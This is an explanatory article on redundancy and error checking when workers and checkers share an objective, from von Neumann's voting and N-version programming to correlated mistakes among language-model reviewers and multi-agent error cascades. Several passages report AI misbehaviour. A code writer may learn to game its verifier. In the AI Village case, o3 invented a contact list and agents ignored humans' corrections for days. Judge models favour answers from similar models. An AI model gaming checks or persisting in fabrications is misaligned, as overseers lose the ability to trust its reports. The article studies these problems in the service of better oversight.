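# Redundancy and error checking in systems whose components share one optimisation objective

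## What does redundancy promise when all components serve one objective?

In engineering, redundancy means giving a system more components than its task needs, so that it keeps working when one fails. A second engine on an aircraft is redundant in this sense, and so is a second person checking a calculation. Error checking is a form of redundancy in which one component looks for mistakes in what another produces. Banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and software firms rely on it, and so do teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and act in steps.

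In many of these systems, every component also serves one objective, meaning that all of them are rewarded, trained or selected by the same measure of success. A firm may pay both its programmers and its testers for shipping on time, or a laboratory may train a model that writes code and a model that reviews it on the same score. How well the checking works then depends on exactly what the components share and whether the objective is the right one.

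### A program and its reviewer

Take a programmer who writes changes to a payment system and a colleague who reads each change before it goes live. The programmer is the worker, the component that produces the output. The reviewer is the checker, the component whose task is to find errors in it. ("Component" covers any part of a system that acts or judges: a person, an agent, a program, a model.)

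The reviewer's miss rate is the share of real errors the reviewer fails to report, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer reports as wrong. Suppose the programmer submits 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain an error. A reviewer who flags 90 of the faulty changes and 45 of the 900 sound ones has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Even so, a third of the reviewer's reports (45 of 135) are false, because there are nine times as many sound changes as faulty ones.

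Reducing misses tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated reviewer that OpenAI trained to check code written by people or by its own coding model, Codex. They accepted somewhat more misses in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers bypass a reviewer that raises too many. They consider a comment worth making when the expected benefit of a correct finding exceeds the effort of having a person verify it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These figures don't measure the miss rate, because they exclude errors the reviewer didn't comment on.

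### The arithmetic of independence

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). A third such reviewer reduces this to 0.1%. However, false alarms become more common if an objection from any one reviewer holds up a change. Two reviewers who each independently object to 5% of sound changes together hold up 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²).

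Engineers use the same multiplication to certify machines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation regulation, gives the example of two elements that each fail with probability 0.0001 over some period, and so fail together with probability 0.00000001. This method appeals to regulators because it yields reliabilities far higher than a laboratory test could demonstrate. The US aviation authority asks for no more than one failure in a billion hours from safety-critical parts, and nobody can run a test for that long.

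This result depends on the two reviewers' misses being independent. In general, the probability that both reviewers miss an error is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the second reviewer's miss rate *on the errors that the first one missed*. If their misses are independent, the second rate is still 10%. If it is 50%, because errors that slip past one reviewer are hard for the other too, the pair misses 5% of errors. If it is 100%, the pair misses 10%, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. Error correlation is the degree to which components fail on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, and Downer notes that real systems fail more often than the calculations allow.

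Voting is another way to use spare components. If three components answer the same yes-or-no question and each errs independently with probability p, the majority is wrong when exactly two err, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three err, with probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which is 2.8% at p = 0.1. Voting gains nothing at p = 0.5, and above that it makes errors more likely. If each component is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

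The mathematician John von Neumann derived this result in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), while asking how to build a dependable computer from undependable parts. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and taking the majority's answer as true. He required that errors on the three lines entering the vote be independent, and that the three lines always carry the same signal when the machine is working properly. If these conditions fail, the only safe bound is the sum of the separate error probabilities, so each operation may add error and a long chain of operations becomes useless.

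Von Neumann also considered a voter that can fail. If three components err independently with probability p, and the voter that takes their majority errs with probability ε, the output errs with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). Over a long series of such votes, the error settles a little above ε if ε is below one sixth. For example, a voter that errs 8% of the time gives a final error of about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error approaches one half, and the output carries no information. A system with a single final voter also can't be more reliable than that voter. Von Neumann got past this limit by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines and shuffling the lines between stages to keep the errors statistically independent. Even in this founding text, the designer has to produce independence and keep restoring it.

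Computer engineers adopted the simpler triplicate scheme. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk simulated a triplicated machine on an IBM 704 and worked out the effect of imperfect voters. According to a NASA design text, as individual components improved, it became preferable to triplicate whole memories or arithmetic units, which kept the voting circuitry small relative to the units it checked.

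The political scientist Martin Landau carried the argument into public administration in 1969, in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He opened with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for an impaired rudder. Landau was arguing against the administrator's ideal of agencies that fit together exactly and never overlap. Citing von Neumann, he stressed that it takes only "arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a post on the blog Acquisition Talk, quotes the passage and contrasts it with a process that has no redundancy, in which a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, all succeed only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

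Doran reports in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that most scholars still regarded overlapping government programmes as waste, while a few defended pairs such as food stamps and the earned income tax credit, which both relieve poverty. That defence uses the engineers' condition that the success of one programme must not depend on that of the other. Unlike relays, agencies also choose how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier writers had taken agencies' behaviour as given and so left out competition and collective action problems, where each party leaves the effort to the others.

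### Payoff, training signal and origin

Two components that "share an objective" may have any of three things in common, and these can occur apart.

Two components share a payoff when the same outcome counts as success for both while they work. Suppose a programmer and a reviewer trained in different countries and think about code differently, but each receives a bonus if the release goes out by the end of the quarter. Their errors may be independent, yet every serious flaw the reviewer reports puts the reviewer's own bonus at risk.

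Two components share a training signal if the same score shaped both during training, whatever they are rewarded for now. Suppose two companies build language models with different designs and different text, then train them to write and judge code against the same public set of automated tests. If no test involves a leap year, neither model is penalised for ignoring leap years, and both may learn to ignore them. A buyer who later uses one model to check the other could then miss leap-year errors, even though the suppliers are unrelated. Cases where only the score is shared are probably uncommon, since developers who borrow a score often borrow data as well.

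Origin covers the data, the design and, for a trained model, the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The European rocket Ariane 5 is the clearest example because neither training nor pay influenced its components. On its first flight, in June 1996, the guidance software produced a number too large for the system to handle. The computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it produced the same number and, as Downer recounts, shut down a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

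A common origin often brings the other two with it, because the easiest way to get a checker is to copy the worker. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, but Trębacz and colleagues kept part of the training signal separate. They treat the deployed reviewer as a separate training task from the automated checks that grade the code writer, partly because a writer trained hard against one verifier may learn to produce whatever it approves. They also look for signs that the model has learned to game its own checks, but concede that there is no clean, direct way to measure this.

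The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem does not fix the other. A different bonus scheme would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, and a reviewer trained in another school of programming would still be working for the same bonus.

### Errors of execution and errors in the objective

The errors discussed so far are errors of execution, in which an output falls short of a correct goal. The goal itself can also be wrong. Suppose the payment system's specification requires rounding every item up to the next cent, but the contract with customers allows rounding only on the total. If a programmer rounds items down, that is an error of execution, and a reviewer can find it by comparing the code with the specification. If the programmer rounds every item up as specified, customers pay too much, but every reviewer who makes the same comparison will approve the code. The reviewers'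 joint miss rate for this error is therefore 1, however many of them there are and however independently they think.

Redundancy can greatly reduce errors of execution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With twenty disks it takes just over a million moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves should fail after about a hundred. Their system, MAKER, treats each move as a separate task and samples answers from a language model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer comes up with probability p against a single rival, it wins the vote with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves roughly one wrong move in a million. A lead of four leaves one in about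 96 million, which gives the whole run a 99% chance of having no errors. The system also discards malformed answers, on the theory that they signal errors that several samples may share. It completed the million-step task without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues say they study execution and take the definition of each step as given. Their method requires the right answer to be likely and no wrong answer to be more likely. If the objective is wrong and the instructions call for the wrong move, a competent model will choose that move nearly every time, and more votes will make the wrong result more certain. In von Neumann's equations, repeated majority votes likewise push a starting error above one half towards certainty, while they reduce one that starts below one half.

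### How an error passes from one component to the next

Reviewers may read the same change in parallel, but in many systems each component builds on the previous one's output. *Redundancy Killers*, a 1998 engineering paper, distinguishes pairs of failures that are unrelated, pairs with a common external cause, and pairs in which one failure causes the other. Only for unrelated failures can the individual probabilities be multiplied to find the probability that both occur.

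In a chain of agents, the critical event is one agent adopting another's error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines propagation as the next agent carrying a false statement from its context into its own output, and false consensus as the statement spreading beyond a set share of the system and staying there for several rounds. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the receiving agent passes on an upstream error, corrects it, or replaces a correct upstream answer with a wrong one. Another agent can therefore add errors as well as remove them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures the net effect as a ratio, which is below one when a chain reduces the error it received and above one when the chain amplifies it. In the model of *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), the damage depends on where in the network the error enters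 and which agent's output the system finally uses.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five hand-offs between the first wrong step and the visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the state of the task and sent it to another agent, and the system then acted on it. Of 29 runs of one system, Magentic-One, 90% contained evidence against the error that no agent used. In 41%, some component detected a problem, but no effective action followed. Every run in the sample had failed, so these figures cannot show how many other errors agents stopped.

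Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest that agents correct so little because they check the piece they received and lose sight of the original task. They cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure and later agents repaired only a small fraction of earlier errors.

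An error in a shared record can also return to its source looking like confirmation. Von Neumann noticed the mechanical version, in which a signal loops back to the part that emitted it and one error persists until another happens to reverse it. Reid and colleagues describe a modern case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file under the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and the four spent days searching for the contents while humans repeatedly told them there were none. The agents had a common task but came from different developers, and Reid and colleagues conclude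 that mixing models can weaken such a cascade without preventing it.

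## Do separately built checkers miss the same errors?

The AI Village agents spread a mistake by reading each other's files. One remedy is to prevent this contact, which software engineers have tried since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, list several early uses, including two separately written programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg, where any disagreement turned the signals red. The reliability calculations for such systems assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

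### Why teams that never talk still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption fails. They considered a program picked at random from all those that competent teams might write for a given specification. An input's difficulty, θ, is the probability that this program fails on it. θ is close to zero for inputs that almost every team handles correctly, and higher for inputs that many teams get wrong.

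Now pick a second program independently of the first. On an input with difficulty θ, both programs fail with probability θ². The system will meet many different inputs, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² across them. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

P(both fail) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the failure rate of a single program, so the first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and two independently written programs fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply.

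Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and each program has a 1% chance of failing on an easy input and a 50% chance on a hard one. A single program then fails on 5.9% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5). If the failures of two programs were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.35% of them (0.059²). They actually fail together on 2.5% (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251), about seven times as many, and nearly all of these joint failures are on hard inputs. When the first program fails, the second has a 43% chance of failing too (0.0251 / 0.059).

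Neither team has influenced the other here, and on any single input their programs fail independently. But if the first program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the second program is likely to fail on it too.

The same formula works for checkers if errors replace inputs and misses replace failures. θ is then the probability that a randomly built checker misses a particular error. If θ is close to 1 for a class of errors, that class is a blind spot for nearly every checker one could build, meaning the checker almost always misses those errors, and adding another checker makes little difference.

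Adding versions also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In the example, three programs all fail on 1.25% of inputs, compared with 0.02% under independence. A single program is wrong 5.9% of the time. A majority vote among the three is wrong 5.0% of the time, but would be wrong 1.0% of the time if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for when several versions are better than one.

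The model is hard to use for forecasting. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper on the same problem, describes it as essentially conceptual, because its predictions depend on the variance, which engineers cannot easily estimate. They would need many versions of the same program to do so, and few projects can afford more than two or three.

### Different methods can have different difficulties

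Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams use different methods, such as different design techniques. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each input now has two difficulties, θ_A and θ_B. The probability of a joint failure becomes

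P(both fail) = (mean θ_A) × (mean θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Designers can do better than independence, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the earlier example, if the 10% of inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and a different 10% are hard for B, each program still fails 5.9% of the time. Both fail together on 0.11% of inputs (0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5), which is less than a third of what independence predicts.

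The formula also implies that a mixed pair never fails together more often than the worse of the two same-method pairs, but it can fail together more often than the better one. If method A is much better than method B, two A programs may fail together less often than one of each.

Failures in real programs can be negatively correlated, so that they coincide less often than they would if they were independent. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a protection system for a nuclear reactor. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and compared how often each pair caused a joint failure with the rate expected under independence. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures ranged from far above 1 to far below it. The pairs with strong negative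 correlation were in similar functions in two programs. When these functions failed, one always produced a 1 and the other always produced a 0. Since the correct answer was either 1 or 0, they could never both be wrong at the same time.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same requirements. The program was part of a simulated anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had already revised the requirements to fix ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. The students could use textbooks but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment,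 with a different set for each program so that a common set wouldn't filter out common faults.

All 27 programs then ran on a million random cases, computing 241 results for each. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already run on several million cases.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, the separate failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases, and far fewer than one in which four or more programs failed together. Four or more failed together on 361 cases, and eight did on two cases.

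The pairs included in these totals differ greatly. The table below compares four pairs, each with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine. The expected number is the product of the two programs' failure rates, multiplied by a million.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
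| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Version 20 failed on every case that version 8 failed on, even though their programmers studied at universities on opposite sides of the country. By contrast, versions 6 and 22 were close to independent. Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both models above describe a randomly chosen pair on average. An engineer, however, wants to know about one specific pair.

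The faults help explain the pattern. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled only one of the two ways this can happen. In one pair of programs with this fault, one program failed 231 times, including all 37 times the other failed. Faults that occurred in only one program tended to be slips, such as typing the wrong array index.

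About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alternatively, programmers may also make plenty of individual mistakes, but compilers and testing catch those more easily, so most of the mistakes that remain are shared.

Majority voting still cut failures in the experiment by a factor of about 18, from 0.07% of cases for a single program to about 0.004% for an average set of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, so someone who certified the system on that assumption would have understated its failure rate by a factor of almost 40.

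### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected to this result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics' main objection was that the student programmers had followed a casual process, so the experiment measured bad programming instead of N-version programming done properly. They also considered the acceptance test too short and the program too small, and said that their own six-language experiment had produced very few identical faults.

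Knight and Leveson's best response is to this last claim. They argued that you cannot tell from the number of identical faults whether programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own data, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had done so. They found no sign that the six-language experiment had ever tested independence. They also replied that their programs failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates. On size, they pointed out that the programs on both sides were tiny by industrial standards (theirs averaged 554 lines, and the critics' version in the same programming language had 1,288).

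They also noted that the critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving little room for the programs to differ. This problem applies to redundancy more generally, because a voter can only work with comparable outputs, and the more intermediate results it compares, the more the specification has to constrain how each team works.

A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later repeated the test with 20 programs for a different application and also rejected independence. This makes it hard to blame the result on one class of students, although students wrote the programs in all of these experiments. Knight and Leveson think professionals' mistakes might be more alike than students', since students' errors may be more random, but nobody had tested this.

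Bishop raises a different doubt, about the task. The anti-missile program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if at least one condition is true, so an error in one condition is hidden whenever another is true. Suppose two programs each have an internal error, the errors occur independently at rates a and b, and each shows up only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on a fraction P₀ of inputs. The programs then visibly fail at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together at rate abP₀. If their visible failures were independent, the joint rate would be abP₀², so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as expected. If P₀ is 1%, they are 100 times as common, even though the programmers made unrelated mistakes.

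Bishop therefore considers the anti-missile program something of a worst case. The objection limits how far the size of the effect generalises, but it doesn't justify assuming that programs fail independently. Masking is another way inputs can differ in difficulty, and Bishop expects some of it in every program. The NASA programs had little scope for masking, yet the average set of three still failed only about four times less often than a single program. A later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell used more thorough testing and a stricter process, and the improvement was about 13-fold.

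Several of these experiments also traced shared faults to the specification. In one German experiment, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those that came from the specification. Shared errors would therefore have made up a larger proportion of the errors left for any later vote to catch.

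Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001) that separately developed versions clearly deliver some gain in reliability over a single version. There was still no agreement on the size of the gain, and no good way to work it out for a particular system.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Developers of AI systems face the N-version question again, because they often ask one company's model to check another's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

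On Helm, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Nearly every pair agreed more often than the random level. The highest agreement was between a Google model and one from the company Writer, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public source links the two.

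Random choice is a weak baseline, because a multiple-choice question often has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes. But it fits a common kind of checking, in which the checker works out its own answer and approves the worker's if the two match. Such a checker approves a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong answer itself, so on Helm, when both models are wrong, it lets the error through about 60% of the time.

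Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes pairs of models agree. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that this rises to 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing a checker from another company therefore does little to reduce the overlap, at least for multiple-choice questions. Choosing a more accurate checker may increase it, although that checker would also make fewer mistakes in total.

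To see how shared errors affect evaluation, they used one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked right wherever the grading model had made the same mistake. The overstatement was especially large for models from the same company as the grading model. The method also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grading model had got wrong.

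Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. This matters because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and otherwise unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they already match on 82%. The measure, called CAPA, is

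κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies, and 1 means complete agreement.

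Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

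Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding on accuracy, though the two teams used overlapping kinds of multiple-choice questions. Errors in the official answers can explain some of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two excellent models will both give the true answer, and the researchers will count this as the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. It is unclear how much of the rise this explains.

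### A high correlation that is easy to misread

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been decided. Each error was the model's forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models act like a single oracle with some noise, and that three such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

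That conclusion is too strong. A model's error is the difference between its forecast and the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors are highly correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters write down unrelated random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the errors of Spiro's models.

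A fairer test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro reports that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which points to a common tendency. But the correlation of 0.77 should not count as a measure of how many blind spots the models share.

The models were also newer than many of the questions, so they may have seen the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models had been extremely confident and right, the correlation hardly changed.

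### Does a second reviewer from another company find more?

The studies above measure answers to questions, whereas a code reviewer has to find errors in a long piece of work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this kind of review more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each piece, making 150. Several models then reviewed the work. Song compared two reviews by Claude, each in a new session without the conversation that had produced the work, with one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

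The two Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), and the mixed pair found 85 (56.7%). Song estimates the gain at 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those Claude missed. Using a different model therefore helped, but less than the multiplication rule implies, as Eckhardt and Lee would predict. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share found from 56.7% to only 58.0%.

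Some kinds of error were also harder to find than others. In a typical review, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors, but only 26% of the errors about how something would work in its real environment and 21% of those where a needed function was missing. The same-model reviews found 48%, 13% and 19% respectively, so they were weak on the same kinds of error.

The experiment does not show whether the mixed pair did better because the models were different or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. On the work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Claude's three review runs also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. The second Claude review in the headline comparison was therefore much weaker than the GPT-5.4 review it was compared with. This is the case in Littlewood and Miller's model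 where one method is better overall and two copies of it may do as well as a mixture.

There are other reasons for caution. Song's paper is a single-author preprint without formal peer review. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, partly by looking for keywords in Korean. It may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. Song also excluded one set of earlier Claude reviews because he could not confirm that the text was unedited model output. When he repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than the same-model pair, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

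In one result that runs against the usual advice, Claude reviewed its own programs at least as well as any outside model did, as measured by a score that combines errors found with false alarms. On tutorials, every outside reviewer did better than every version of Claude. Song suggests that a model may understand the structure of its own code better, but did not test this. If it is true, a common origin has a benefit as well as a drawback, and the best choice of checker depends on the type of work.

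### Making one model approach a problem in two ways

A developer can also try to create Littlewood and Miller's diversity of method within a single model. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for formal specifications in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. A formal specification states in logic what a program should do, so that a computer can check the program against it. A language model can write one from a description in ordinary language, but the specification may be wrong.

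In one example, the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications sampled from a Qwen model, five were correct. Eight were the same wrong one, which also allows −1 when such a position exists, so a vote would choose it.

Dai and colleagues instead build two artificial languages for each task. Both can express the right specification, but they divide it up differently, so the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer in the second. The model writes the specification once in each language, and the system accepts it only if a logic solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Compared with the best alternative they tried, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another. Using two different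 languages was not enough on its own. When they built each language from a random half of the model's earlier attempts, the same mistake could appear in both, and sometimes only one of the two led to the right answer.

The two answers came from the same weights and training, yet their errors became less alike. Where a designer can control how a component approaches its task, varying that approach may reduce shared errors more than buying a model from a different supplier. The method needs an exact way to compare the two results. The solver provides one for logic, but none exists for a tutorial or a business plan.

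### Shared data or a shared objective?

None of these studies separates the effect of a shared objective from that of shared data. Kim and colleagues could compare models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, but companies rarely publish what they trained a model on or how they scored it. Spiro lists overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, and says his study cannot separate their effects. The reviewers in Song's experiment differed in all of these respects and also in ability.

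A clean experiment would train at least four groups of models, one for each combination of same or different data and same or different scoring, and keep accuracy equal across the groups. If models with the same scoring made more similar errors, whatever their data, the shared objective would be the cause. The experiment would also need a separate group for joint training, because adjusting a worker and a checker together may make their errors more alike.

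Knight and Leveson's students had taken different courses at different universities, and no training algorithm had adjusted them to a common score, but they still made errors on the same geometry problems. The most diverse group in such an experiment would therefore probably still share some errors, even if its checkers had different data and different objectives. The effect of a shared objective would be any overlap beyond that level.

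## Why would a component with the same goal stop checking?

The programmers and models in the studies above were trying to get the right answer and still made the same mistakes. A checker can also miss an error it would easily have found, because it did not look. This can happen in two situations even when all members of a team want the same result. In some teams, the members share the reward but each bears the burden of its own effort, so each does better by leaving the checking to others. In other teams, the members share that burden too, and nobody gains by slacking, but one member's checking is useless until another member also changes what it does.

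### Shared rewards and private effort

Suppose ten reviewers each have a separate batch of work to check and split all gains equally. Checking a batch takes time and attention worth 1 to the reviewer and catches an error, which is worth 6 to the team. A reviewer who checks therefore gains 0.6 but gives up 1, so she doesn't check. The others are in the same position, so the team forgoes a net gain of 50 (10 × (6 − 1)). In general, if a catch is worth V to the team, checking takes effort worth c, and n members share the gain, a member checks only if V/n is greater than c. In this example, that requires a team of five or fewer.

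Economists call this free-riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no way of dividing the proceeds solves it if the team pays out everything it earns and can observe only its total output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in full. To stop a member from slacking, the team must cut that member's pay by at least as much as slacking saves them. But nobody can see who slacked, so a drop in output has to cut every member's pay by that much. In the example, one unchecked batch lowers the team's output from 60 to 54. Deterring all ten members takes pay cuts of at least 1 each, or 10 in total, but total pay falls by only 6 because the team still pays out everything it earns.

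With five members, the pay cuts would fit within the lost output, but only because checking in the example is all or nothing. In Holmstrom's model, members can vary their effort smoothly, and at the most efficient level the burden of the last bit of effort equals the value of the output it adds. The cuts needed to deter n members add up to n times the lost output. This is impossible for any team of two or more, because total pay can fall only by the amount of output lost.

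The remedy is to pay out only part of what the team produces. Suppose each reviewer receives 2 if the team produces the full 60, and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who skips a batch then saves 1 but loses 2. The team pays out only 20 of the 60, and someone outside it, such as an owner, can keep the rest. Holmstrom took this as a reason why firms with separate owners may do better than partnerships.

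The scheme has two weaknesses when the work is checking. First, the owner has to measure the total, but a missed error may stay hidden for years. Second, nobody checking is also a stable outcome, because a reviewer who expects a colleague to skip a batch has no reason to check her own if the team will miss its target anyway.

Free-riding does not even require members to split the gain. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers n people who all monitor the same system, each of whom suffers the full penalty B if an error gets through. Each pays for their own attention, which costs more the lower they want their miss rate, m, to be. If an error occurs with probability a, each monitor wants to minimise

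a × (product of everyone's miss rates) × B + c(m),

where c(m) is the cost of achieving miss rate m. As more monitors join, someone else is more likely to catch the error, so each of them relaxes.

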